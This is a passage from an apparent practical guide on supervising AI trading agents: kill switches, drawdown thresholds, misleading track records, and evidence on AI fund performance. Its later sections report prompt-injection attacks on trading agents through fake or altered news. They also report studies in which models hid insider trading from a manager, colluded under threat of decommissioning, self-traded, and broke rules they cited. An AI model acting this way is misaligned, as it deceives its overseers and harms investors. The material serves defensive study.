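The people named in the procedure need to practice it. RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their shutdown arrangements every year, and CME recommends that customers make a test call to its support desk at a quiet time while they have orders in the market. The owner can run a similar test for the price of one share. The agent places an order to buy one share slightly below the market price, and the owner runs through the procedure on a phone, timing each step. They should check whether the order stays open after they revoke the agent's access and whether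 cancelling it works. The second person should do this alone at least once.

ESMA suggests retesting an algorithm after any change to its kill switch. Retail brokers change their agent products so often that an annual rehearsal may not be frequent enough for their customers.

### Where a switch at the broker fails

An owner who types "stop trading" into a chat window relies on the agent to read the message, understand it and obey. A switch at the broker works without the agent's cooperation because the broker's software rejects the agent's orders, much as a custodian refuses a withdrawal. This holds as long as the agent can't restore its own access and has no other way to trade, such as a browser where the owner is logged in.

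Speed is a harder problem. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was unrealistic to expect people to review automated actions at the speed of AI agents (Adoni 2026, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*). She pointed to kill switches and to circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. But a kill switch that a person has to press is also slow. Robinhood warns customers that an agent's strategy may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time (Inskip).

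RTS 6 requires firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. In that time, the faulty program in the SEC's market access example would have sent 5,000 orders worth $30 million. Pre-trade limits have to contain the damage in those first seconds. Slowing the agent down also helps, and Interactive Brokers slows orders from connected agents.

Stopping the agent does not make a thinly traded share easier to sell. If the agent has put $100,000 into a company whose shares trade only $50,000 a day, and the owner sells at a tenth of that volume to avoid pushing the price down, the sale takes 20 trading days. The owner has to prevent this before the agent trades, with a list of permitted investments or a lower position limit for shares that rarely trade.

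Using several brokers creates another gap, because each can block only the orders sent through it. If the agent holds shares at one broker and the hedge at another, a block at the first leaves it free to trade the hedge. It might even respond to rejected orders by trading more at the second broker. Someone has to stop the agent at both brokers, and the simplest way to avoid the problem is to give it an account at only one.

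Finally, people hesitate to stop a system that is making money. Barings kept funding Leeson while he reported large, false profits. If an agent has earned $150,000 by September and then starts trading in ways nobody can explain, the person who can stop it may worry more about missing further profits than about losing money.

It helps to estimate the cost of a false alarm in advance. An agent expected to earn 10 percent a year on $1 million makes about $400 per trading day. A needless one-day stop should cost no more than that on average, especially since the account keeps its shares. At $400 each, 50 false alarms would cost about as much as one $20,000 loss. A stop would cost more for a strategy that has to adjust its positions all day.

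RTS 6 also requires monitoring by people who don't report to the trader in charge of the algorithm. In a small firm, this could mean giving the kill switch to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's results. That person will still find the switch hard to use if nobody can run the portfolio without the agent.

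## Deciding how much capital the agent trades

A kill switch is for an agent that has gone wrong. When an agent follows its instructions and stays within its limits but still loses money, the usual response is to give it less capital to trade. The person or committee that makes this decision is called the allocator. In the running example, the allocator is the owner.

Multi-manager hedge funds split their clients' money among separate trading teams, and a central group constantly decides how much each team may trade. The funds expect some traders to fail, so they agree in advance what will happen when one does. An owner can likewise set how much an AI agent may trade and decide in advance what will happen if it fails.

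### How hedge funds give capital and take it back

A manager's starting capital depends largely on how much they have managed before, according to Aurum's *Multi-strategy hedge fund primer* (2024). The fund adds more as the manager's team grows, and may take some back if the manager performs badly or leaves much of the money unused. The manager and the fund's risk team typically agree on what the manager may trade and how concentrated the portfolio may be. They may also agree on a loss at which the manager has to cut risk, and a larger loss at which the contract ends.

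Millennium, one of the largest of these funds, has the best-known thresholds. It takes back half of a manager's capital after a 5 percent loss ($50 million out of $1 billion) and will probably dismiss the manager after a 7.5 percent loss ($75 million). These figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in eFinancialCareers' *32-year-old macro trader leaves $50m hedge fund job with possible clawback risk*. Hedgeweek's *Millennium posts rare monthly loss amid index rebalancing trades* gives the same percentages and adds that the firm can make exceptions.

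Other funds rely more on judgement. Citadel has no strict cut-off, and Balyasny presents itself as more willing to discuss losses, according to eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*. Millennium also uses some discretion, and reportedly cut one trader's capital from $2 billion to $1.5 billion although his losses had not reached a formal limit.

An allocator who uses judgement can ask why a manager lost money and leave capital with one whose reasoning was sound. But people who have backed a trader tend to find reasons to delay cutting the trader's capital, and a fixed rule doesn't depend on their willingness to act. A fixed rule also suits AI agents because an agent can produce a fluent explanation for almost any loss, and the owner may not be able to tell whether it is sound.

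Some hedge funds give money to outside firms much as the owner gives it to the agent. The outside firm trades in a separately managed account while the fund keeps control of the assets, as Aurum explains. The fund can then take capital back relatively easily, because the outside firm never held it. In early November 2026, Millennium withdrew more than $1.5 billion, including borrowed money, from two outside managers after both had lost money, according to HedgeCo's *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration* (2026).

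### Millennium's thresholds in the $1 million account

Suppose the owner adopts the 5 and 7.5 percent thresholds. When losses reduce the account to $950,000, the owner withdraws half, leaving the agent with $475,000. If the agent loses another $25,000, its total loss reaches $75,000 and the mandate ends. The owner then has $925,000, which is the $475,000 withdrawn earlier plus the $450,000 left in the account.

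That second loss is 2.5 percent of the original $1 million but 5.3 percent of what the agent had left, and descriptions of the rule don't always make clear which base they use. Another eFinancialCareers article says that managers who lose 5 percent have their capital halved and are usually fired if they lose "another 2.5%". If a reader took that to mean 2.5 percent of the reduced account, the mandate would end after a further loss of only $11,875. Writing the thresholds in dollars avoids this ambiguity.

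The owner also has to choose a starting point for measuring losses. If the account grows from $1 million to $1.2 million, a 5 percent drawdown from that peak brings it to $1.14 million, and the owner would halve the agent's capital while it was still $140,000 ahead. If the owner measured from the original $1 million, the agent could lose $250,000 from the peak before the owner halved its capital. Measuring from the peak protects past profits, but it also penalises a profitable agent whose results are uneven.

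The agent's other limits need to shrink along with its capital. A position limit of $100,000 in one company is 10 percent of the original account but 21 percent of $475,000. A daily loss limit of $20,000 would let the agent use up most of its remaining $25,000 allowance in one day.

A more serious difficulty is that Millennium's thresholds suit portfolios the agent can't build. Many stock-picking teams at multi-manager funds sell short to hedge against a general fall in prices. The agent can't sell short in the cash account, so it will usually lose money when the market falls, even if it picks stocks well.

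A hedged portfolio might have an expected return of 5 percent a year and a volatility, the typical size of its yearly swings, of 4 percent. If its returns follow a bell curve and the owner checks it daily, it has roughly a 2 to 3 percent chance of falling 5 percent below its starting value within a year. On the same assumptions, a portfolio of ordinary shares with an expected return of 8 percent and a volatility of 16 percent has about a 60 percent chance of doing so. Under Millennium's rule, a competent agent that owned ordinary shares would more likely than not have its trading capital cut in half in its first year.

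The owner can deal with this by comparing the account with an index fund, which follows the market. If the market falls by 8 percent and the account by 9 percent, the agent is only one point behind and keeps its capital. The owner has still lost $90,000, though, so a second, wider limit should apply to the loss itself. That limit depends on how much the owner can afford to lose. Someone who can afford to lose $200,000 might end the mandate when the account falls to $800,000, whatever the market has done.

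Tight thresholds affect how people trade as well as how much they lose. One portfolio manager told eFinancialCareers that, with so little room for losses, "your time horizon for trades needs to be short". An agent that expects a share to recover over two years can't wait that long if a bad month will cost it half its capital.

Traders close to the final threshold may also have a reason to gamble. A senior insider at one of these funds told eFinancialCareers that a manager facing a loss of $10 million to $20 million may be better off losing more, being let go and starting again at another firm. An AI agent has no next employer, but if its instructions tell it to get back to $1 million by the end of the year, a large bet may be the only way it can comply. The owner should set the thresholds outside the agent and leave recovery targets out of its instructions.

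If many allocators use similar thresholds, they may all sell at once. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that multi-manager funds' correlated trading and aggressive risk management could make markets less stable during stress, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE’s Bailey warns of potential multi-strat stability risks*. AI agents on retail platforms still trade far too little money for their owners' thresholds to have this effect.

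### Leaving profits in the account or paying them out

An agent's capital can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. If the agent earns 10 percent a year and the owner leaves the profits in the account, $1 million becomes about $2.59 million after ten years. If the owner's other $9 million stood still, the agent's share of the fortune would rise from 10 percent to 22 percent. (Whether this counts as the agent gaining power is a separate question.)

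The alternative is to pay the profits out. The agent starts every year with $1 million, and the owner receives $100,000 at the end of the year. After ten years the owner has $1 million in the account and another $1 million outside it, plus whatever the withdrawn money has earned. The total is less than $2.59 million unless the owner earns as high a return on the withdrawals as the agent does on the account.

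But if the agent loses 60 percent at the end of the tenth year, the account that kept its profits falls from $2.59 million to $1.04 million. The account that paid them out falls from $1 million to $400,000, which leaves the owner with $1.4 million including the $1 million already paid out. Paying out profits therefore means the owner earns less if the agent is as good as it looks, but it reduces the loss if the agent isn't.

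Payouts also test whether the profits are real. Suppose the agent buys a large holding in a thinly traded company and pushes up the price in doing so. The broker's statement will show a gain because it values every share at the latest price, but the owner won't know how much of that gain is real until someone tries to sell the shares.

Selling shares to fund a withdrawal may make tax due sooner, and small, frequent withdrawals are a nuisance. As a reasonable compromise, the owner might set a ceiling of, say, $1.2 million and withdraw anything above it once a quarter. If the agent's performance justifies a larger account, the owner can decide to raise the ceiling.

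The limits on the agent's trades need the same attention. An owner who sets every limit as a percentage of the account agrees in advance to larger orders as the account grows. A cap of 2 percent, for example, rises to nearly $52,000 an order when the account reaches $2.59 million, while a cap of $20,000 stays fixed.

The owner should not apply the same method in reverse by automatically refilling the account after a loss, because repeated refills can let a small account lose as much as a large one. If an agent lost $75,000 four times and the owner restored the account to $1 million after each loss, the owner would have lost $300,000, but the account would never have appeared to be down more than 7.5 percent.

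Hedge funds have a related rule about paying their managers. According to a regulatory filing quoted by eFinancialCareers, a Millennium manager who loses money one year generally has to earn it back before receiving any performance pay. The company that supplies an AI agent may also charge a share of the profits. Without a similar rule, it would collect a fee on an agent that lost $100,000 one year and made $100,000 the next, even though the owner had gained nothing over the two years.

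### How a losing strategy can look good for years

All these decisions rely on the agent's record, which can be badly misleading. Imagine a strategy that gains 0.5 percent in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60 percent in the other. Its average monthly return is

0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60% = −0.105%,

so it loses money on average. Yet the chance of getting through 24 months without the big loss is 0.99 multiplied by itself 24 times, or 79 percent. If 100 owners each ran such an agent for two years, about 79 of them would have a perfect record to admire.

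The average understates the damage to an account that keeps its profits, because recovering from a 60 percent loss takes a 150 percent gain. An account that starts with $1 million ends with about $655,000 after 99 good months and one bad one.

An agent can produce this pattern by selling options that pay out if the market crashes. The buyers pay a small premium every month, as they would for insurance, and in most months the agent keeps it. Even if no one intends to deceive, an agent that searches recent price data for steady profits may find this strategy simply because the data contain no crash.

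Drawdown thresholds don't help much here. After 24 good months, the account stands at about $1.13 million, so the thresholds measured from its peak are at roughly $1.07 million and $1.04 million. The loss takes it to $451,000, possibly overnight or in a market with no buyers, so the account passes both thresholds before anyone can act. If the owner, pleased with the record, had added another $1 million at the end of the second year, the loss would be about $1.28 million, ten times what the agent had earned.

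Professional traders with good records also suffer large losses. In February 2025, two of Millennium's most successful managers each lost hundreds of millions of dollars betting on which shares would enter and leave market indexes. The strategy had previously earned the firm billions, according to Hedgeweek. Years of profits had not shown how much it could lose, though the losses don't mean it was a bad strategy.

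Examining what the agent holds is more useful than examining what it has earned. Aurum describes risk teams that run stress tests, which estimate how a portfolio would do in a past or invented crisis. The owner can ask the broker, or someone independent of the agent, what the account would be worth if the market suddenly fell by 30 percent. If the agent has been selling crash insurance, the answer would be alarming even after 24 months of gains.

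Even an agent that takes no hidden risks can build a good record through luck. If an owner tries 20 agents that have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, two or three of them will probably beat it three years in a row. Trying 20 different prompts with one agent has the same effect. Zhu and Cai point out that an experimenter can vary the prompt, the agent's memory, the model version and the period tested, so the best result from a long search is weak evidence of future performance.

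The time needed to separate skill from luck is longer than most people expect. By the usual statistical standard, the number of years is about

(2 × volatility ÷ excess return)²,

where the excess return is how far the agent beats the market in an average year, and the volatility is how much that margin varies. An agent that beats the market by 5 percent a year, with a volatility of 10 percent, needs 16 years to prove it. If it beats the market by 2 percent, it needs 100. An agent that makes many small, unrelated bets can have a much steadier margin and may need only a year or two, but few agents that hold a portfolio of large companies will be in that position.

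An AI agent's track record is harder to interpret than a human manager's because developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may invest quite differently under the same product name. Zhu and Cai sensibly recommend starting a new record whenever the model changes, but most agents will then never have a record long enough to judge whether they are skilled.

### How AI has performed with real or prospective money

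Most published results for AI investing come from backtests, in which researchers apply a strategy to past prices. Language models make backtests especially unreliable because a model may have read about the events it is supposed to predict. Backtests of older kinds of machine learning have a similar problem. Zhu and Cai describe one strategy whose reported profits disappeared once researchers corrected the dates when its data became available.

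A prospective test avoids this by recording each decision before the outcome is known. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for portfolios every day from August 2025. In some prompts they asked for shares to hold for a year, and in others they asked the model to manage an existing portfolio. The test used no real money, so it leaves out any effect the trades would have had on prices.

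The models chose narrow, risky portfolios. ChatGPT 5.0 held about 20 companies and kept 18 to 20 percent of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini held a median of only 4.5 companies, according to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study. When a model had no limit on risk, its portfolio tended to move 1.6 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. At that rate, a market fall of just over 3 percent would take the $1 million account to its first threshold. Media attention was the main factor in the models' choices, and the companies they chose received nearly ten times as much news coverage as the average firm.

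Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 1.7 percentage points, or $17,000 on $1 million. But much of this margin came from owning a type of share that was doing well at the time. When each share was compared with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the margin fell to 0.6 points, which could easily be luck.

Trading costs would reduce it further. The Claude portfolios replaced about 9 percent of their holdings each day, or around $22.6 million of trades a year on a $1 million portfolio. If trading cost 0.05 percent of each trade's value, the owner would pay over $11,000 a year. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) notes that the researchers tested prompts of the kind an ordinary household might write. A professional might therefore get better results.

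A different prospective test had a more encouraging result. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had a language model rate every share in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, each day from April 2025, and found that the ratings predicted returns. The design may explain some of the difference, because a model that has to assess 1,000 companies one by one can't simply name the famous ones. Ratings that predict returns may still not earn a profit after costs.

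Supervision may also help. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four models with three styles of prompt. The models misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next and relied on outdated or invented information, but with suitable guidance and supervision they showed some ability to beat the market.

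In October 2025, Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded cryptocurrency contracts on Hyperliquid with $10,000 of real money. The company wanted to find out whether a language model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance", according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. When the contest ended on 3 November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 finished with between $4,126 and $5,799, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Together, the six models lost about 30 percent of their money.

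The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best, because each model traded one account for a little over two weeks. DeepSeek was leading with a gain of 46 percent when Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* described the contest. It finished with a gain of 5 percent, so its account had fallen at least 28 percent from its peak.

A drawdown rule would have reduced the losses in the contest. The four losing models lost about $20,400 in total. If Nof1 had promptly stopped each of them after a 7.5 percent loss, they would have lost about $3,000. But the same rule might also have stopped Qwen, the eventual winner, if it had been down 7.5 percent at any point.

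Hedge funds offer a longer record with much more money. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. Before 2017, funds whose descriptions mentioned using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals beat the rest by about half a percentage point a month. Since then, the difference has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that adopted AI early, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). The most likely explanation is competition, since a method stops being profitable once enough investors use it.

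The same study found that AI-driven funds' returns were barely correlated with one another, averaging 0.021 compared with 0.124 for other funds. Every model in the household study favoured large technology companies, but those models were general chatbots, whereas the hedge funds built their own systems with their own data. An owner who divided $1 million among three popular chatbots could end up with largely the same shares in all three portfolios.

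In July 2024, Bridgewater, a large American hedge fund firm, launched a fund that relies mainly on machine learning for its investment decisions. It began with about $2 billion from clients. Private funds don't have to publish their returns, and a little over two years would be a short record.

Evidence also suggests that generative AI helps professionals who already have an advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted it earned 3 to 5 percent more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. The study used ChatGPT's outages to check that the tool caused the difference. Other kinds of investment firm saw no significant gain, and the hedge funds' gains came partly from their AI specialists. These were companies using an AI tool, which is quite different from an agent investing alone.

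The table compares the evidence that comes closest to an AI managing money.

| Evidence | Period | Capital and who set it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlin and colleagues | From August 2025 | None, as the portfolios were hypothetical | No significant excess return after adjustment |
| Alpha Arena | October to November 2025 | $10,000 for each model, set by Nof1 | Two models gained and four lost |
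| AI-driven hedge funds in Chen and colleagues | 2005 to 2024 | About $12 billion in 2024, from the funds' investors | Ahead by about 0.5 points a month before 2017, no clear lead since |
| Bridgewater's machine-learning fund | Since July 2024 | About $2 billion at launch, from clients | Private |

This evidence is consistent with Zhu and Cai's conclusion that no general AI method has been publicly shown to earn lasting excess returns after costs. Current agents might still be able to, since the chatbots in the household study and Alpha Arena date from 2025 and their developers have since released much more capable ones. But competing investors can use the newer models too, so a more capable agent may not earn higher returns.

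### Raising the capital in stages

An owner who can't tell whether an agent is skilled can still cheaply test whether it behaves properly. Zhu and Cai recommend a sequence of tests that starts with past data the agent hasn't seen and a replay of past events. The agent then makes decisions about live markets without sending orders, and next sends simulated orders through a broker. It trades real money only after these tests, starting with a small amount that the owner increases if trading goes well.

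Each stage can reveal something the previous one can't. Simulated orders test the connection to the broker, but the simulation may fill them at prices no real seller would have offered. A $1,000 account shows what prices the agent actually gets, but not whether larger orders would move them. An owner could then increase the capital to $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, comparing expected and actual prices at each step.

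At each step the owner should check whether the agent kept to its mandate, whether its stated reasons matched its trades and whether its costs were close to the forecast. A few months are enough to judge these things, but not its returns. Good behaviour doesn't guarantee profit, so the maximum capital the agent trades should depend on how much the owner can afford to lose.

In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders remain cautious, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in urging caution, but the risk of rogue agents is a good reason to move slowly.

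When the developer replaces the model, the owner should move the agent back a stage or two. Suppose an agent has reached $1 million when its developer switches it to a new model. The owner could cut the account to $100,000 for a month while the new model records what it would have done with the other $900,000. If the agent would normally earn 10 percent a year, the owner would miss about $7,500 in profit that month, a tenth of the loss that would end the agent's mandate.

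## What an agent can do with trading authority alone

An agent that can't withdraw the owner's money can still transfer it to someone else by overpaying them for shares. Suppose the agent manages a $1 million account. A thief quietly buys 50,000 shares of a tiny, thinly traded company at $1 each, about what they are worth, then tricks the agent into buying them all at $2. The account pays $100,000 for shares worth about $50,000, so the owner loses about $50,000, which the thief gains. The trade settles normally because the account receives the shares when it pays for them.

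The loss depends on how far the price is from fair value. If the agent had paid 3 percent too much for its $100,000 position, the owner would have lost about $3,000.

### Japan's hijacked brokerage accounts

In 2025 criminals used stolen passwords to do this on a large scale in Japan. A thief who broke into a Japanese brokerage account couldn't easily take the cash, because withdrawing it required a bank account in the victim's name. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* explains that the thieves instead sold the victim's investments and used the proceeds to buy obscure shares that the thieves apparently already owned. These purchases pushed up the price, and the thieves then sold their own shares.

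One victim told Bloomberg that he had lost around ¥50 million, or about $355,000, according to an April 2025 article republished by Claims Journal. He had only ever bought index funds, but someone used his account to buy individual stocks with borrowed money. A phone notification alerted him, and his broker said it couldn't freeze the account. He said one of the stocks was DesignOne Japan. On the day of the notification, 5.8 million of its shares changed hands, compared with a daily average of 194,000 over the previous six months.

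Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) counted 9,348 fraudulent trades from January to October 2025, worth about ¥711 billion (roughly $5 billion), according to Jiji Press' *2 Chinese Arrested over Securities Account Hijacking* (2025). This figure is the value of the trades, not the losses. The FSA's *Unauthorised Access and Trading on Internet Trading Services* (2026) lists sales and purchases separately, and its revised figures for the same ten months total 9,578 trades, with about ¥388 billion of sales and ¥342 billion of purchases. The ¥711 billion must therefore combine the two, although the thieves mostly paid for the purchases with money from the sales.

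If a thief sells $100,000 of a victim's index fund and buys $100,000 of an inflated share, the combined total of sales and purchases rises by $200,000. If the share is worth half its price, the victim has lost $50,000. The total rises again if the thief makes more trades in the same account.

The Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission's *Filing of a Criminal Charge Regarding Market Manipulation Case Involving Unauthorized Access* (2025) accused a precious-metals company and its director of manipulating the shares of Tokyo-listed Wilson Learning Worldwide on 17 March 2025. It alleges that the director and his unidentified partners used the company's account and ten hijacked accounts to buy 1,394,300 shares at rising prices. They also placed orders for another 494,100 shares at lower prices to make the share look popular. In prearranged trades covering 527,600 shares, the company sold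 and nine of the hijacked accounts bought at the same price. The company then sold 722,900 shares on the market at the inflated price.

The Tokyo District Court (2026) convicted both in March 2026. It found that the share price had risen from ¥84 to ¥110 in about two hours. The director had put ¥100 million into the scheme, some of it borrowed from relatives and acquaintances, but hadn't hijacked the accounts himself. The court gave him a suspended prison sentence and ordered the forfeiture of about ¥78 million, which equals the full proceeds of selling 722,900 shares at ¥108. Police sources put the profit at only about ¥8.6 million, according to Jiji Press.

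The hijackings have since become much rarer but haven't stopped. The FSA recorded three fraudulent trades in September 2026 and 139 in October, when thieves sold about ¥4.8 billion of victims' investments, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *139 Unauthorised Trades in Brokerage Accounts in October* (2026). Brokers are now making customers log in with passkeys, which are harder to steal than passwords.

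Passkeys don't help if the attacker bypasses the login page. In October 2026, attackers broke into the systems of a contractor to the broker Iwai Cosmo and placed orders in seven customers' accounts, five of which went through, according to *Cyberattack on Iwai Cosmo Securities* (Mimura, 2026). The broker restored the accounts at no cost to the customers. Its chairman has said the attackers may have been manipulating thinly traded shares, according to *On the Eve of a Cyber Emergency* (Nonaka, 2026).

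### Tricking the agent instead of stealing a login

A thief may not need to log in to an account if its owner uses an AI agent, because influencing what the agent reads may be enough. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests of such attacks. In one, a program called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and revised it based on how a trading agent reacted. About 69 percent of the fake stories made it into the agent's decision-making, and 26.7 percent led it to trade differently.

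A real thief usually can't watch the agent's reactions, so the success rate would probably be lower. But the thief can publish a false story where thousands of agents will read it, and needs only a few of them to buy.

In another test, researchers altered one day's headlines by hiding text in them and replacing letters with lookalikes. Annual returns fell by as much as 17.7 percentage points, and by 3.67 points on average, which would be $36,700 on the $1 million account.

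Rules in the agent's prompt reduce unauthorised actions but don't prevent them. One study made 36 attempts to get an agent to take unauthorised actions. The agent accepted all 36 when it had no rules and 20 when its prompt contained them. Separate software that checked each proposed trade against the agent's mandate and approvals blocked every attack and allowed all eight legitimate trades. The result is encouraging, but this was a small test of the mechanism, and the software can only enforce the mandate it is given. If the owner lets the agent buy any listed share, the agent is authorised to pay $2 for a share worth $1.

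### Keeping the agent to shares that trade heavily

A price collar and a daily loss limit can fail to catch an overpriced purchase of a thinly traded share, because both rely on market prices, which the agent's own orders can move.

Suppose the thief's stock is worth $1 a share and the thief has pushed its price to about $1.90. The agent places five orders of $20,000, a minute apart, at $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10. Each price is less than 3 percent above the one before, so a collar based on the last trade lets all five through. The broker values the whole holding at the latest price, so the account shows a gain of about $5,100. But the shares are worth only $1 each, so the owner has lost almost $50,000. The daily loss limit will react only when the price falls, and by then there may be no buyers.

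Small steps of this kind could have produced the whole price rise in the Tokyo case. Nine purchases, each 3 percent above the last, take a price from ¥84 to almost ¥110. A 3 percent collar fixed at ¥84 for the day would have blocked every purchase above ¥86.52, but a thief could still raise the price a little each day.

Restricting the agent to shares that trade in large volumes helps most, because it makes overpricing difficult. The market fills a buy order from the cheapest sellers first. In a share that trades $500 million a day, there are usually many sellers close to the current price, so a thief who asks for 3 percent more won't get the trade. Moving the price would also be expensive for the thief. The agent's $100,000 position is 0.02 percent of a day's trading in that share, but two days' trading in a share that trades $50,000 a day.

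The owner should limit the agent to a list of approved shares rather than ban specific ones. Claims Journal reported that in spring 2025 some Japanese brokers stopped accepting orders to buy certain Chinese, American and Japanese shares. That protected customers from thefts involving the shares the brokers knew about, but thieves could switch to others.

Restricting an agent to a list of heavily traded shares rules out small companies, where an agent that can read hundreds of obscure company reports might be most useful. The list also needs regular review, because a share that is easy to trade today may not be after a scandal.

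An owner who wants to hold some small companies can set a lower position cap for them. If the cap is $5,000, buying a full position at double its fair value loses $2,500. The owner also needs a cap on small companies as a group, since an agent could lose half the account by putting $100,000 into each of ten overpriced stocks.

### Orders that mislead other traders

The trades from the hijacked accounts in Tokyo also harmed strangers, because anyone who bought Wilson Learning shares late that afternoon paid an inflated price. An AI agent could cause the same harm if someone tricked it, or if it discovered that misleading orders were profitable. The account's owner might then have to explain the orders, since brokers treat an agent's trades as the customer's own.

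*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models place suspicious orders while doing legitimate work. It ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 through 1,680 sessions in a simulated market. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and once a minute the model saw the market's orders and its own trades and replied with new orders. In some sessions the model had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply. In others it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time.

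Neither model set off an alert when it was only buying. As market makers, they set off alerts only by trading with themselves, when a new order matched one of their own waiting orders. People do this deliberately to make a share look more heavily traded than it is, but the alerts couldn't show whether the models' self-trading was deliberate.

Without controls, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding one sentence about conduct to its prompt reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions, with or without that sentence.

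Pre-trade checks stopped all self-trading, but they also reduced the amount Sonnet bought and sold by about 15 percent. Only 16 of the 89 rejections were for self-trading. Most came from a rule limiting how many different prices Sonnet could quote at once, so an owner could block self-trading alone with a much smaller reduction in trading. The price rule, however, is meant to stop an agent from piling up orders to create a false impression of demand.

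A clean record under such checks is weak evidence that the agent behaves well. If a check rejects every self-trade before it reaches the market, surveillance software will never find one, even if the agent attempts them. The researchers' automated searches also found order patterns that their surveillance rules missed, but a more sensitive detector wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a simulated market maker that was trading legitimately.

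The researchers also asked Sonnet to devise a manipulative strategy, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one wording of the request, so this doesn't show that it would always refuse. Their main tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off and were too short to show what an agent might learn from months of trading.

Even when surveillance finds a suspicious price rise, it can be hard to tell who caused it deliberately. Some people who owned the targeted shares in Japan profited by luck, and brokers said they couldn't tell them apart from the offenders. In August 2025, the brokers' association was still planning to discuss whether and how its members could identify offenders' accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Brokers Seek to Identify Hackers After Fraud Surges* (2025).

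Some manipulation requires more than trading authority. In a simulation that Ren and colleagues describe, a trading program could also use a language model to post on social media. The program learned to mislead another trader who followed public sentiment, and raised its profit by about 50 percent. This result is a good reason not to let an investment agent post in public.

### Trading on inside information

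Insider trading means trading on important information that the public doesn't have, in breach of a duty not to use it. In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known test of whether an AI would do this by having GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio.

The researchers pressured the model to perform and gave it a private tip about a merger. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 used the tip more often than not, and that when its manager asked about the trade, it generally concealed why it had made it. When the researchers forbade illegal trading in the firmest terms they tried, it almost never used the tip.

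The experiment showed that a model could break the law and conceal it without anyone asking it to. But the researchers designed the scenario to be tempting, and developers have since released much more advanced models, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this today.

Researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026) adds a version in which the firm may replace or delete an agent that misses its target. In other versions, the agent has already declined to use the tip, either because using it is wrong or because someone might find out. The reason matters to an owner because an agent that worries only about detection may behave differently when nobody seems to be watching.

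Newer evidence on pressure is mixed. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested ten language models in a simulated economy. All ten made more misaligned choices when the prompt described a desperate situation, by an average of 14.83 percentage points on the study's measure. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents whose revenue was actually falling and found no detectable increase in misaligned messages, but its estimate was so imprecise that falling revenue could have cut the odds of such a message by about 70 percent or more than doubled them.

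Neither study tested insider trading. The difference may arise because models respond more strongly to being told they are desperate than to poor results. If so, an owner can remove much of the danger by leaving threats out of the agent's instructions.

Keeping inside information away from the agent is more reliable. An owner who sits on the board of a listed company shouldn't connect the agent to their work email, and should take that company off the list of permitted shares. Removing the company from the list isn't enough on its own, because an agent that has read about a secret takeover could buy a competitor's shares instead. An agent that sounds law-abiding isn't a sufficient safeguard either. In ReguSim, a simulation that Ren and colleagues also review, agents cited the rules and still attempted orders that broke them.

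### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading algorithms can also harm other investors by trading less aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several traders had private information about an asset's value. Each trader was a reinforcement-learning program that tried different actions and learned to repeat the profitable ones.

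If such traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know, and the price quickly moves towards the asset's true value. These programs learned to trade less, so the price revealed less of their information and they all earned more. They did this without communicating or being told to cooperate.

In some of the simulated markets, the programs learned to limit their trading because if one traded too heavily, the others would do the same and profits would fall for everyone. In noisier markets, faulty learning had the same effect. A program that tried heavy trading and lost money through bad luck tended not to try it again, so eventually all the programs traded lightly. An investigator would find no agreement between the programs in either case.

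Language models have colluded in simulated markets too. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI agents acted as sellers. A fictional chief executive warned some of them that they would be "decommissioned" if they didn't keep their profit margins healthy. In another version, an overseer checked the sellers' messages for signs of collusion. The sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Ren and colleagues report that the chief executive's warning increased collusion and the overseer reduced it.

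Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't reliably catch this. In another study in the same review, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

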